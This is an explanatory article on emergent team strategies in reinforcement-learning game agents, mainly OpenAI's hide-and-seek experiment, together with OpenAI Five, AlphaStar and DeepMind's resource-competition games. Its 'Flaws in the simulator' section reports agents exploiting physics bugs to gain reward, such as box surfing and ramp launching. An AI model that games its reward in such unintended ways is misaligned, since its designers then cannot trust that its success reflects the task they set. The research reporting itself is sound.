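# Emergent collective strategies in team-trained game-playing agents

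## How agents are trained to play as a team

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Games suit it well because they have clear rules and a score, and a computer can play them millions of times. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI applied the method at very large scale to four games. Some of the resulting agents locked tools away from their opponents, confined their opponents or held territory against them, although nobody had programmed these strategies. It is disputed how much of this behaviour came from the reward, the rules of the game, human examples or the training itself.

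DeepMind's first project was capture the flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to carry each other's flag home (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). OpenAI's OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy a building in each other's base. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army. Its final version ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The fourth and simplest game is hide-and-seek,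 which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI built in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps for *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*.

### Learning from reward

At each step in any of these games, an agent receives an observation, which may be the pixels on a screen or a list of objects and their positions. It picks an action, the game moves on one step, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The function that turns observations into actions is the policy. In all four projects, the policy is a neural network that keeps a memory from one step to the next. The network has 1.6 million adjustable numbers in hide-and-seek and about 159 million in OpenAI Five. In each project, the network assigns a probability to each available action, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities.

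Training raises the return, not the next reward. The return is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1. Small differences in γ greatly change the weight of later rewards. The capture-the-flag agents act 15 times a second with γ = 0.99, so a reward one minute away counts for about a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. Berner and colleagues used values much closer to 1 and lengthened OpenAI Five's horizon from one minute of play to fourteen during training. AlphaStar does not discount the reward for winning.

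The training program improves the policy by comparing how each action turned out with what was expected. A second function, the critic, predicts the return from the current situation, and an action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Both OpenAI projects used proximal policy optimization, a version of this procedure that limits how far one update can go. If A is the advantage and l is the action's new probability divided by its old one, training maximises the average of the smaller of l × A and the same product with l held between 0.8 and 1.2 (the limits in hide-and-seek). Raising a good action's probability by more than a fifth in one round therefore does not increase this average any further.

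The hard part is credit assignment, working out which of many actions caused a result. A capture-the-flag match lasts five minutes and takes 4,500 actions from each player. When Jaderberg and colleagues gave a comparison agent only +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, it learned nothing. The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which adds rewards for intermediate events. OpenAI Five's heroes receive 5 for winning, 0.006 for each unit of gold and −1 for dying. The developers chose these weights at the start, using their knowledge of Dota 2. The capture-the-flag agents learn their own weights for thirteen game events, such as picking up a flag. Hide-and-seek agents don't need a shaped reward, because they receive their basic reward at every step once a preparation phase is over.

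### Opponents and teammates

An agent learning a game also needs opponents. In self-play, these are present or past copies of the agent itself, so their skill is close to its own and the contest stays even enough for it to learn from. Each improvement on one side also creates a new problem for the other. In hide-and-seek, once hiders learn to build a shelter, seekers that could only chase must find a way in. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence of problems, created by competing learners for one another, an autocurriculum.

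A known weakness of self-play is that an agent can cycle through strategies indefinitely, forgetting how to beat opponents it no longer meets. This can happen when strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Jaderberg and colleagues considered plain self-play potentially unstable and instead trained a population of 30 different agents. Vinyals and colleagues built a league, a population of agents that train against one another under rules for choosing opponents.

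All four games are zero-sum in their final result, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A shaped reward can break this property, since both teams in Dota 2 can collect gold at once. Berner and colleagues restored it by subtracting the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. Before two further adjustments for game time and teammates, a hero who picks up 100 gold receives a reward of 0.6, and each of the five opponents loses 0.12, or 0.6 in total. Keeping 100 gold from an opponent is therefore worth as much to the team as collecting 100 gold. Making the rewards zero-sum gives agents a reason to deny resources to opponents, even if the designers did not intend it.

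A team reward gives every member the same amount for the team's result. In hide-and-seek, each hider receives +1 at a step if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. This rewards hiders for keeping one another hidden, but it also adds a second credit problem, because a hider that did everything right still receives −1 when a teammate wanders into view. OpenAI Five handles this problem with team spirit, a setting that controls how much training averages a hero's reward with its teammates' rewards.

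In parameter sharing, every team member runs a copy of one network. The copies can still behave differently because each has its own observations and memory. In Dota 2, teammates share their vision, so the five heroes receive almost the same observations, and an extra input identifies the hero each copy controls. In hide-and-seek, the hiders and their opponents, the seekers, all share one network, which receives each agent's role as an input. Sharing reduces the experience each agent needs, because what happens to any copy trains all of them. Baker and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks, which went through the same six stages of strategy but needed more games.

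Agents that see only part of the game can learn from a critic that receives the full state of the game during training. A hide-and-seek agent perceives only the objects and players that are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, but its critic also receives information outside that view, including what walls conceal. The finished agent plays without this hidden information, because only the policy chooses actions and the critic is not used after training. The benefit can be large. When Baker and colleagues limited the critic to the agent's own view and kept the computing budget the same, their agents never got past the third of the six stages. AlphaStar's critic receives the opponent's observations as well as the player's own. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% without it.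 OpenAI Five and the capture-the-flag agents were trained without such a critic, and Berner and colleagues named it as a promising addition for Dota 2.

### Three things called a team

The word "team" covers very different arrangements in these projects, and what counts as cooperation depends on which one is meant.

Capture the flag comes closest to the everyday sense of playing as a team. Each side has two players, each with its own network. For every training match, the system picks one agent at random from the 30, adds three others, favouring agents of similar skill, and splits the four into two teams at random, so partners in one match may be opponents in the next. Teammates win or lose together, but each learns from its own weighting of game events, so their rewards during play are not strictly the same. Training also periodically replaces a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one,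 sometimes changing the copy's reward weights and learning settings. Some agents therefore have networks copied from the same agent, but an agent's partner will not necessarily behave exactly as it does.

OpenAI Five and the main hide-and-seek runs use teams made up of copies of one network that share a reward, with five copies per team in Dota 2 and one to three in hide-and-seek. The copies act separately, without a central controller, but each has learned alongside partners with identical parameters. This makes coordination easier, and it makes success weaker evidence of how well an agent would play with a different kind of partner.

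AlphaStar plays one against one, so it has no teammates. A single network gives orders to a whole army, and each of its actions specifies what to do, which units should do it and where. The units have no observations, memory or reward of their own, so when two groups attack from different sides, one player is carrying out one plan. AlphaStar's league is a population of training opponents, not a team. It had twelve learning members: three main agents, one for each of the game's three factions, and nine exploiters, whose job was to find weaknesses in the others. Frozen copies of these members brought the league to almost 900 players.

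| System | Players per side | Networks | Reward | Opponents in training | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 2 in training | 30, each with its own parameters; a different one for each player in a match | Each agent's own learned weights for 13 game events, tuned towards winning | Agents of similar skill from the same population, which also supplies teammates | None for the policy |
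| OpenAI Five | 5 | 1, in five copies | Winning plus shaped reward, made zero-sum and partly or wholly averaged over the team | Latest version (80%) and older versions (20%) | Only item purchases from human games, to vary what heroes buy in training |
| Hide-and-seek | 1 to 3 | 1, in copies on both sides | Team reward of +1 or −1 at each step for being hidden or seen; −10 for leaving the play area | Self-play | None |
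| AlphaStar | 1 | 1 per player; 12 in training at a time | Win, draw or loss, plus extra reward for following human strategies | League of current and past agents | 971,000 human games to imitate, then a penalty for straying from human play |

The last column shows only part of the human contribution. Even a system trained without recorded human games can contain a good deal of human opinion about how to play. OpenAI Five's developers wrote scripts for buying items and choosing which abilities to improve, and the thirteen events in capture the flag come from the points system of Quake III Arena.

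### Denial, control and emergence

Resource denial means keeping opponents from something they could use, whether or not the agent uses it too. For example, a hider might lock a ramp in place and never climb it. A control strategy limits what opponents can do or where they can go, as when hiders push boxes into the doorways of a room. The two overlap, since locking a ramp takes away a tool and also blocks a way in.

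An emergent strategy is one that agents find in training without a designer having programmed it or named it in the reward. The term does not imply that the agents understand or intend what they do. Some strategies only appear to be emergent. For example, Dota players can "deny" by killing one of their own side's computer-controlled soldiers before the enemy can benefit from it. This is a form of resource denial, but it is not emergent in OpenAI Five because the heroes earn a reward of 0.15 for each deny. AlphaStar's strategies are harder to classify, because it may have learned some of them from human replays even though they appear nowhere in its code.

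One way to sort team strategies is to ask whether the designers rewarded them directly, though the answer is often a matter of degree. Hide-and-seek agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, whereas OpenAI Five was rewarded for some twenty kinds of event, and Berner and colleagues thought this shaped reward had probably influenced its style of play. A strategy may also lie one step away from a rewarded event, and then it takes judgement to decide how much was left for the agents to discover.

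A strategy that emerges in team training may require an opponent but not a teammate. Hiders would have little reason to build a shelter if nobody were looking for them, but a single hider might still build one. Training with one player on each side can test this. If a lone agent arrives at the same strategy, competition was enough, and having a teammate at most made the strategy quicker to emerge or more thorough. AlphaStar played one-on-one, so its strategies did not require a teammate.

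A strategy that works in training may fail when the setting changes, for example with a larger team, an unfamiliar partner, a new map, an altered rule or a physical robot in place of a simulated one. Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents in two-against-two games and then tested them with other team sizes, on unseen maps and with human partners. The copies in OpenAI Five trained only with one another, so it is unclear how well they would play with other teammates. Baker and colleagues found that their agents were very good at exploiting small inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and a strategy that depends on such an inaccuracy will fail wherever the physics is right.

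## Hide-and-seek: how agents learned to lock tools away

Of the four games, hide-and-seek is the clearest example of agents learning to keep tools from their opponents. Its reward depends almost entirely on who can see whom, so a box or ramp is useful to an agent only if it helps block or open a line of sight.

### The rules

Baker and colleagues put one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a space with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, turn, drag nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Seekers can climb a ramp the hiders have locked, but cannot move it.

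A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96 (40% of the game), the seekers cannot move and neither team receives a reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the team reward is +1 or −1, so a hider team's total lies between −144 and +144. The main version of the game has no food to collect or guard.

These rules make it easy to deny an opponent a tool. The preparation phase gives hiders time to work without interference, and a lock takes one action and can last for the whole game. If any agent could undo any lock, locking a ramp would only delay the seekers by a few steps. The designers did not tell the agents to lock ramps, but their rule that only the team that locked an object can unlock it makes doing so worthwhile.

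### Six phases

Early in training, the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run away. Running is a poor defence for a team that shares its reward, and the hiders would earn much more reward by finding a place where the seekers cannot see them.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learn to build a shelter. During the preparation phase, they drag boxes into doorways or against existing walls and lock them, so they are enclosed when the seekers start to move. Chasing no longer works, and the seekers lose a point at every step unless they can get in. They need a ramp to get over the walls, so the ramps, which were of little use while the hiders ran about in the open, become useful to them.

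The seekers need another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp to the wall of the shelter, run up it and jump in. Within a further 10 million games, the hiders learn a form of resource denial. During the preparation phase, they take the ramps to the edge of the play area, lock them there so the seekers cannot use them, and then build their shelter far away.

The hiders probably learned to lock the ramp away so much faster than the seekers learned to use it because the hiders already knew how to drag and lock other objects. The seekers had to discover a sequence of actions (find the ramp, drag it to the right wall, climb, jump) that brought no reward until the last step.

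Ramp locking worked until about 380 million games into training, roughly 270 million after the hiders had begun to do it. The seekers then learned box surfing, in which they drag an unlocked box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. Locking a ramp kept the seekers from moving it but not from climbing it. Because the seekers could surf on any unlocked box, the hiders learned in the sixth phase to lock every box, including those they did not need for the shelter, before closing themselves in.

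OpenAI wrote in its account of the project that it had not known the environment supported some of these strategies, which fits the definition of an emergent strategy well. The designers therefore could not have predicted how many phases there would be. The long interval before box surfing shows that a strategy can look final for hundreds of millions of games when it is not.

### How a later reward reaches an unrewarded lock

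The hiders lock the ramps during the preparation phase, when every reward is zero. A worked example shows why training still reinforces the action. It leaves out discounting at first to keep the arithmetic simple.

A team of hiders that is never found earns +1 at each of the 144 scored steps, for a total of +144. If the seekers instead bring a ramp, get into the shelter after 40 scored steps and keep the hiders in view until the end, the hiders earn 40 − 104 = −64, which is 208 points lower. The seekers' total is the negative of the hiders', so it is 208 points higher.

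Suppose the two games were identical until step 40 of the preparation phase, when a hider locked the ramp in the first game and left it loose in the second. The reward at step 40 is zero in both games, but the return counted from that step is +144 in the first and −64 in the second.

The critic is what connects the two. Say that just before step 40 the critic predicts an even chance of each outcome:

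½ × 144 + ½ × (−64) = 40

If the hider locks the ramp and the critic has learned how a locked ramp affects later reward, its prediction rises from 40 to 144. The advantage of locking is the reward at that step plus the change in the prediction, 0 + (144 − 40) = +104. If the hider leaves the ramp loose, the prediction falls to −64 and the advantage is −104. The full difference of 208 between the two advantages therefore appears at the step where the hider acted, and training makes locking more likely in similar situations.

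The example also shows why the hiders do not lock ramps from the beginning. Until the seekers can use a ramp, the hiders earn +144 whether it is locked or loose, so locking it has an advantage of zero. The advantage becomes positive only after the seekers have learned to climb in.

Discounting changes the figures only moderately. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998 per step, which reduces the gap, as seen from step 40, from 208 to about 155. Their use of generalised advantage estimation matters more. This method adds up the critic's prediction errors at the current step and later steps. With their settings, an error's weight is multiplied by 0.998 × 0.95, or about 0.948, for each step of delay. An error ten steps later still counts for 59% of its size. In the example, the seekers break in 97 steps after the hider's decision about the ramp, and an error at that distance counts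 for only 0.6%.

If the critic does not predict the break-in, almost none of the blame reaches the decision to leave the ramp loose. As the critic learns that hiders are likely to be found whenever a ramp is loose, its prediction falls earlier in the game, until it falls at the moment when the hiders could still have locked the ramp and did not. The program also computed advantages over windows of 160 steps, which is shorter than a game, and used the critic's prediction to stand in for everything after the window, so much depends on how accurate the critic is.

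### What the six phases depended on

Baker and colleagues repeated the training with various parts of it changed and recorded how far the agents got.

| Training set-up | Furthest phase reached |
|---|---|
| Main version, 1 to 3 agents per side, full variation between games | 6 |
| One hider against one seeker, full variation between games | 6 |
| Less variation between games | 2 to 4 |
| Separate networks instead of one shared network | 6, after more games |
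| Critic limited to the agent's own view | 3 |
| Batches of 8,000 or 16,000 samples | Below 4 in the games allowed |

In games with one hider and one seeker, the hider learned to lock ramps away and later to lock all the boxes, so neither tactic for denying the seeker tools needed a teammate. This result matters most for the question of collective strategy.

Variation between games mattered more than the number of players. In the full version, the walls, objects and starting positions change from game to game, so hiders cannot memorise one routine and must learn strategies that work wherever the ramps are. With less variation, the agents stopped developing new strategies at some point between building forts and locking ramps. Some of the simpler versions also had too few objects for the later strategies. If a game has only one box and the hiders use it to block the only door, the seekers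 have no box to surf on, and the last two phases cannot occur.

The agents with the restricted critic learned to use ramps but never to lock them. The worked example suggests a possible reason. A hider inside a closed shelter cannot see whether a ramp outside is loose, and if its critic cannot see the ramp either, the critic can account for the danger only through what the network remembers. This would make it harder for the hiders to learn that a later loss resulted from leaving the ramp unlocked during the preparation phase. The experiment does not prove that this was the cause, because a restricted critic is also worse at predicting everything else.

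The batch is the amount of play the program collects before each round of updates. Each sample is ten steps long, so a batch of 32,000 samples contains 320,000 steps. According to OpenAI, increasing the batch beyond 32,000 saved a lot of time but hardly changed the number of games the agents needed. Runs with batches of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached ramp locking within the games allowed, though they might have with longer training. They probably fell short because a useful new strategy is rare when it first appears, so a small batch contains only a few examples of it, and chance events in other games outweigh them.

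OpenAI also tried training without an opponent, rewarding agents for reaching situations they had seldom visited, a method called count-based exploration. When the count covered only box positions, the agents moved the boxes around without apparent purpose. When it covered everything the hide-and-seek agents observe, the agents handled the objects in even less meaningful ways. Shelter building therefore came from the competition rather than from curiosity about movable objects. However, the comparison relies partly on judging behaviour by eye, and a different exploration reward might have done better.

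### How much of it was teamwork

Hiders on the same team appear to divide the work. A shelter often takes several boxes, and Baker and colleagues observed that each hider brings its own box to the building site. They also found that teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

These gains are small. If each hider were as productive as a lone one, two would lock twice as many boxes and three would lock three times as many. Instead, two lock 1.25 times as many and three lock 1.36 times as many, so the average per hider falls to about 63% of a lone hider's count in a team of two and about 45% in a team of three.

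The figures probably understate how useful a second hider is, because part of the shortfall may have other causes. A game has at most nine boxes and sometimes only three, so a lone hider may already lock most of those within reach. Larger teams may also spend time on tasks the count leaves out, such as moving ramps or making room for one another in the shelter.

The figures do not establish close coordination either, because two hiders that ignored each other and each went to the nearest box would also lock more boxes than one, provided they started in different places. The hiders had probably learned to expect certain behaviour from each other, but a count of locked boxes cannot show this. A better test would replace one hider with an agent that behaves differently and measure how much worse the other does. The evidence supports only that hiders divided the work of carrying boxes to some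 extent, and that a single agent could do everything the team did with fewer boxes.

### Flaws in the simulator

Agents try an enormous number of actions in training, so they are likely to find anything in the simulation that increases their reward. Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's announcement lists four such cases. The best known is box surfing. An agent in this game moves by applying a force to itself, and the force works the same way on top of a box as on the floor. When an agent grabs the box it is standing on and pushes itself forward, the box moves with it. A person who stood on a crate and pulled at it would not move.

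In a second case, hiders took a box and ran away with it indefinitely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects examples of AI systems solving tasks in unintended ways, traces this to early versions of the environment, in which the play area had no boundary. After seeing what agents did, the designers added a penalty for leaving the play area to the otherwise very simple reward, to prevent such behaviour.

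The remaining two exploits involve ramps. Seekers found that they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders found that they could exploit the simulator's contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. This serves the same purpose as locking a ramp at the edge of the map but works better for hiders, because seekers can still use a locked ramp as a step.

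*AI Finds A Way* describes box surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, though the fault seems to lie more narrowly in the movement rule, which the designers chose and the simulator carried out. Either way, the last two phases depend on box surfing. If agents could push themselves only while standing on the floor, locking the ramps might have ended the contest, and the hiders would have had little reason to lock boxes they did not need. The first four phases are better evidence of what competition produces with ordinary physical tools. The last two show that trained agents search their particular world thoroughly and find possibilities its designers overlooked.

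### Later runs by other groups

The closest reproduction comes from *SRL* (2023), which presents a software system for spreading reinforcement learning over thousands of processors. Its developers used the same network and the same environment and learning settings as the 2019 experiment. Their agents learned in turn to chase, build shelters, use ramps and lock ramps. They reached ramp locking up to five times faster than the published time, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI never disclosed how much computing power it had used. None of the existing training systems the developers tried could handle batches of the required size.

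The same group doubled the size of the play area but kept the game at 96 steps, so the hiders had the same time to find the ramps in a larger space. The group trained new agents from scratch rather than testing already trained ones on the larger map. The new agents also learned to lock ramps, but with equal computing power they took almost twice as long.

Two other projects used a smaller version of the game, the quadrant, which has a single room in one corner. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, gave it two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Their agents reached all four phases possible in this version with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. The method saves situations from earlier in training and starts about 70% of games from one of them. It more often picks situations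 where the critic's predictions are changing quickly or the two sides' critics disagree, on the assumption that the agents still have something to learn there.

Chen and colleagues explain why this works using a series of rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which a player is rewarded only for winning every round. With random play, the chance of winning n rounds in a row is 1 in 3ⁿ, or 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds, so the player almost never gets a reward to learn from. If training begins with the last round and works backwards, the number of games needed grows in proportion to n. Using a ramp also takes several correct actions in a row. While the agents were learning to use ramps, the method often started the seeker close to the walls, which shortened the sequence. This suggests that the seekers in the original experiment spent a good part of the 75 million games before they used ramps waiting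 for a lucky sequence of actions.

*AutoDIME* (2022) used two hiders and two seekers in a similar room. A second learning program, the teacher, chose where the boxes and ramps started. These agents also passed through the four phases, although the published progression comes from a single run. The hiders defended themselves by dragging the ramp out of the seekers' reach during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not yet move. *AutoDIME* measured this by how far ramps moved in that period, which is more objective than watching recordings.

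An agent can learn to use a ramp without an opponent that learns. In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021), one seeker learned to use a ramp to reach a single hider that stayed in a fixed place. The five training methods compared scored between 6.4% and 99.7% on this task. In the original experiment, the hiders gave the seekers a reason to use ramps by learning to close the shelter.

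These reproductions are not fully independent of the 2019 experiment. Yi Wu, one of its seven authors, also co-wrote the work by Chen and colleagues and took part in *SRL*. This overlap does not make the results doubtful, and it may have helped the later groups get the details right. But none of these runs produced box surfing or the locking of every box, so the evidence for those two phases is still only OpenAI's own report.

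*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) is much weaker evidence, despite its title. Its agents could fly, so a ramp would have been pointless. The hiders learned to close doors and windows with movable objects, but they were rewarded for each one they closed and practised on levels of increasing difficulty, so this shelter building is not emergent by the definition used for the original game. Without the graded levels, the hiders learned only to run away, even after 3.3 million training steps.

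Kamal and colleagues also claim that their hiders learned to build shelters in 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million. But the 25 million in the original experiment were games of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps in total. The games and rewards also differ between the two experiments, so these figures don't show which hiders learned faster.

Repeating the experiment properly now takes less computing time. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rewrote the environment to run on a single graphics processor at more than 1.9 million steps a second. Simulating the roughly 110 million games up to the locking of ramps would take about four hours at that speed, and the 380 million games up to box surfing would take about thirteen. Training the network would take additional time. A fast simulator makes it feasible to check whether the last two phases appear reliably, but it does not reproduce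 them by itself.

The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), uses pretrained AI models instead of agents that learn from scratch. One hider plays one seeker, and both see the game as generated video images and act by writing short programs. The hider prepares the scene, then hands control to the seeker. After every round of five games, each side writes notes on what it has learned, which it can consult in later rounds. By the fourth round, hiders were building shelters with movable panels, and by the tenth, seekers were carrying ramps to a wall and climbing over it. One seeker that fell short moved the ramp closer and tried again.

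The summary of *AgentGarten* presents its four rounds, compared with the millions of games in the 2019 experiment, as a gain in efficiency. The detailed account rightly withdraws most of that comparison, because the models already had knowledge of objects, tools and geometry from earlier training. Their training data may also have included the wide press coverage of the OpenAI experiment. Their difficulty was carrying out a familiar idea from images alone, whereas the 2019 agents had to discover the idea. The reported milestones also stop at the use of ramps, with no sign yet that the hiders went on to lock the ramps away. In the 2019 experiment, that was the first step that served only to deprive the other side.

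## Keeping opponents from food and territory

In the main version of hide-and-seek, a locked ramp or box mattered only because it affected what the seekers could see. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in three variants that put food on the map. Two years earlier, DeepMind researchers had studied competition for food among agents that had no teammates and earned reward only for what they collected themselves. Comparing the two sets of experiments helps distinguish the kinds of denial a single agent can learn from those that require a team.

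### A fort around the food

In the first variant, five food pellets lie close together in the middle of the map, in an area whose sides are a quarter as long as the room's. Only the hiders receive the food reward, and they share it equally regardless of which one eats. Each pellet can give +1 at every step after the preparation phase, so food can earn up to 5 points a step, compared with 1 for staying hidden. A hider can eat only when it is close to a pellet and can see it, and no hider is visible to the seekers.

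The hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area and build their fort around the food pellets, where they could eat unseen. The amount they ate dropped as the seekers got better at chasing, rose when the hiders learned to build forts, levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again once the hiders learned to defend against the ramps. This showed that a second reward could change where the hiders built, but it is not an example of denying opponents food, because the seekers had no use for the pellets.

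The second variant has three hiders, two seekers, eight elongated boxes and a single pellet. When a hider comes close, the pellet disappears and a new one appears elsewhere in a central square. A fort around the current pellet is soon in the wrong place, so the hiders do best if they enclose the whole square. Whether they learned to do so depended on its size:

| Side of the food square, as a share of the play area's side | Training samples | What the hiders learned |
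|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 15 billion | To enclose the whole square |
| 1/5 | 45 billion | To enclose the whole square |
| 1/4 | Not applicable | To ignore the food and build a small fort for themselves |

A square with a side of 1/5 needs a wall only 20% longer than one with a side of 1/6, but the hiders needed three times as much training to enclose it. They did not enclose a square with a side of 1/4, which needs a wall 25% longer still. An unfinished large fort probably brings less reward than a finished small one, because if one hider is visible, the whole team loses both its food and its hiding reward. Baker and colleagues did not establish whether eight boxes could enclose the largest square, so it is unclear whether the hiders missed a better strategy or none existed.

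### Walling in the seekers

The food protection game removes hiding. Fifty food pellets are scattered over a central square whose sides are two-thirds as long as those of the walled room. When a seeker collects a pellet, each seeker receives +3, each hider receives −3, and the pellet does not reappear. Hiders cannot earn anything from the food, so their only aim is to keep it from the seekers.

Each game has three hiders, two seekers and seven elongated boxes. It lasts 200 steps, and only the hiders can move during the first 100, the preparation phase. The hiders cannot move during the last 60 steps, which are for collecting food, so any barrier has to hold without their help. After the preparation phase, hiders lose a point for each step they spend too close to the outer wall, a penalty meant to keep them in the area with the food.

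After about 70 billion samples, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner of the room and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build one large fort over as much of the food as possible. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in the corner, the third hider quickly fetched a box and placed it so that the two pushers could still get out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes, which made it harder for the seekers to escape.

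Trapping the seekers in a corner worked better than building a fort partly because it took fewer boxes. A wall around all the food would have to be almost three times as long as one side of the room, and the hiders had seven boxes. A corner already has two walls, so one or two boxes can close it. The strategy also depended on the rules, which kept the seekers from moving during the preparation phase but did not stop the hiders from moving them.

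The designers then changed the penalty for being near the wall. The hiders trapped the seekers in a corner every time, but the amount of training this took varied by a factor of four.

| Penalty for hiders near the outer wall | Training samples | How the hiders trapped the seekers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | All the hiders got out before the trap closed |
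| Throughout the game | 140 billion | Hiders stayed nearer the centre and pushed the seekers with an elongated box |

Without the penalty, a hider loses nothing by being shut in, so the team doesn't need to time its exit. When the penalty applies throughout, a hider loses points even for pushing a seeker into the corner, and the hiders learned to use a box to reach further. If a sample is one time step, 70 billion samples come to 350 million games, nearly as many as the 380 million before box surfing appeared in the main version. The hiders therefore needed a great deal of experience to find a plan that seems obvious in hindsight.

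This is the best example of close coordination in the hide-and-seek experiments, since the third hider has to act at the right moment and leave a way out for the others. But the evidence is a description of recorded games, and Baker and colleagues reported a run with a single hider only for the main game, not here. One hider might be able to push two motionless seekers into a corner, one after the other, if 100 steps are enough.

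### Removing a rival when food is scarce

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied two players in a game called Gathering. Each player receives +1 for every apple it collects, and a collected apple grows back after a set number of steps. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a set time. Hits carry no reward or penalty for either player. Unlike the food protection game, Gathering is not zero-sum, because both players can collect apples.

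Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each available action. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one, and it treated the other player as part of its surroundings. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times agents fired the beam divided by the time both were in play. After 40 million training steps, the agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed a rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful.

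Removing a rival helps a player when food is scarce. Suppose apples appear at a rate of 0.2 per step and two players each get half, or 0.1. If one removes the other for 25 steps, it gets the whole supply and gains 2.5 extra apples. It misses about half an apple during the five steps it spends aiming and firing, so it still comes out ahead. If there are more apples than either player can pick up, removing the rival gains nothing and wastes the steps spent aiming.

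The agents' own settings also affected how often they attacked. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards attacked more, probably because the benefit of an attack comes later, in apples collected without interference. Agents with larger networks also attacked more. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, which the researchers attribute to the agents getting better at avoiding the beam. When apples were abundant enough, even agents that weighted later rewards heavily did not learn to attack.

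To classify the conflict, the researchers paired agents trained in peaceful conditions with agents trained in aggressive ones and averaged their scores. Where the result was a social dilemma, it was mostly a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one scores lowest because it never gets the apples to itself, whereas two aggressive players take turns removing each other.

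### Holding a territory

Apples in Gathering grow back however many the players take, but Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a game in which overharvesting can destroy the supply. At each step, a picked apple has a 10% chance of growing back if more than four apples remain within two squares of it, 5% if three or four remain, 1% if one or two remain, and no chance if none remain. A patch picked bare stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Twelve agents learn independently, each rewarded only for its own apples. One hit from another agent's beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

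Individual scores say little about how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures for the whole group:

- Efficiency is the total reward per step.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples, so it falls if they strip the map early.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are not out of the game.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents earn the same and about 0.08 if one of the twelve takes everything.

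Training went through three phases. For about 900 games, the agents wandered and picked apples, and learned not to use the beam because it earned them nothing. They then became so good at harvesting that they emptied the map about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. After about 1,500 games, they began to remove one another, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting levels.

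The apples recovered because the fighting put some agents out of the game, which left fewer picking at any moment and gave the patches time to regrow, not because the agents held back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used up the apples much sooner. Keeping opponents from food can therefore benefit a whole group even though each agent learns to do it for its own gain. Late in training, however, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter how many others did, so the stable outcome was for all of them to use it, although the group would have earned most with seven agents not using it.

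In a second experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to stay in a small part of the map, drive the others out and harvest slowly enough for the apples to keep growing. It collected more than the other agents, which mostly exhausted the apples elsewhere. This agent had no partner, and the designers did not reward it for guarding anything, although they did give it the only weapon.

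The third experiment gave all agents the beam again and varied the walls. Where each region had a single entrance, one agent could defend a region that would otherwise take several to defend. Some agents learned to keep others out, and rewards became much less equal. The first agent to learn kept its advantage on a single-entrance map where one region had denser apples, but not on the basic single-entrance map or on maps with extra entrances or no walls.

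### Recent follow-ups

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) still gives the three phases as the typical course of learning in the commons game. It takes them from earlier work, so it shows that the pattern is widely accepted but doesn't independently confirm it.

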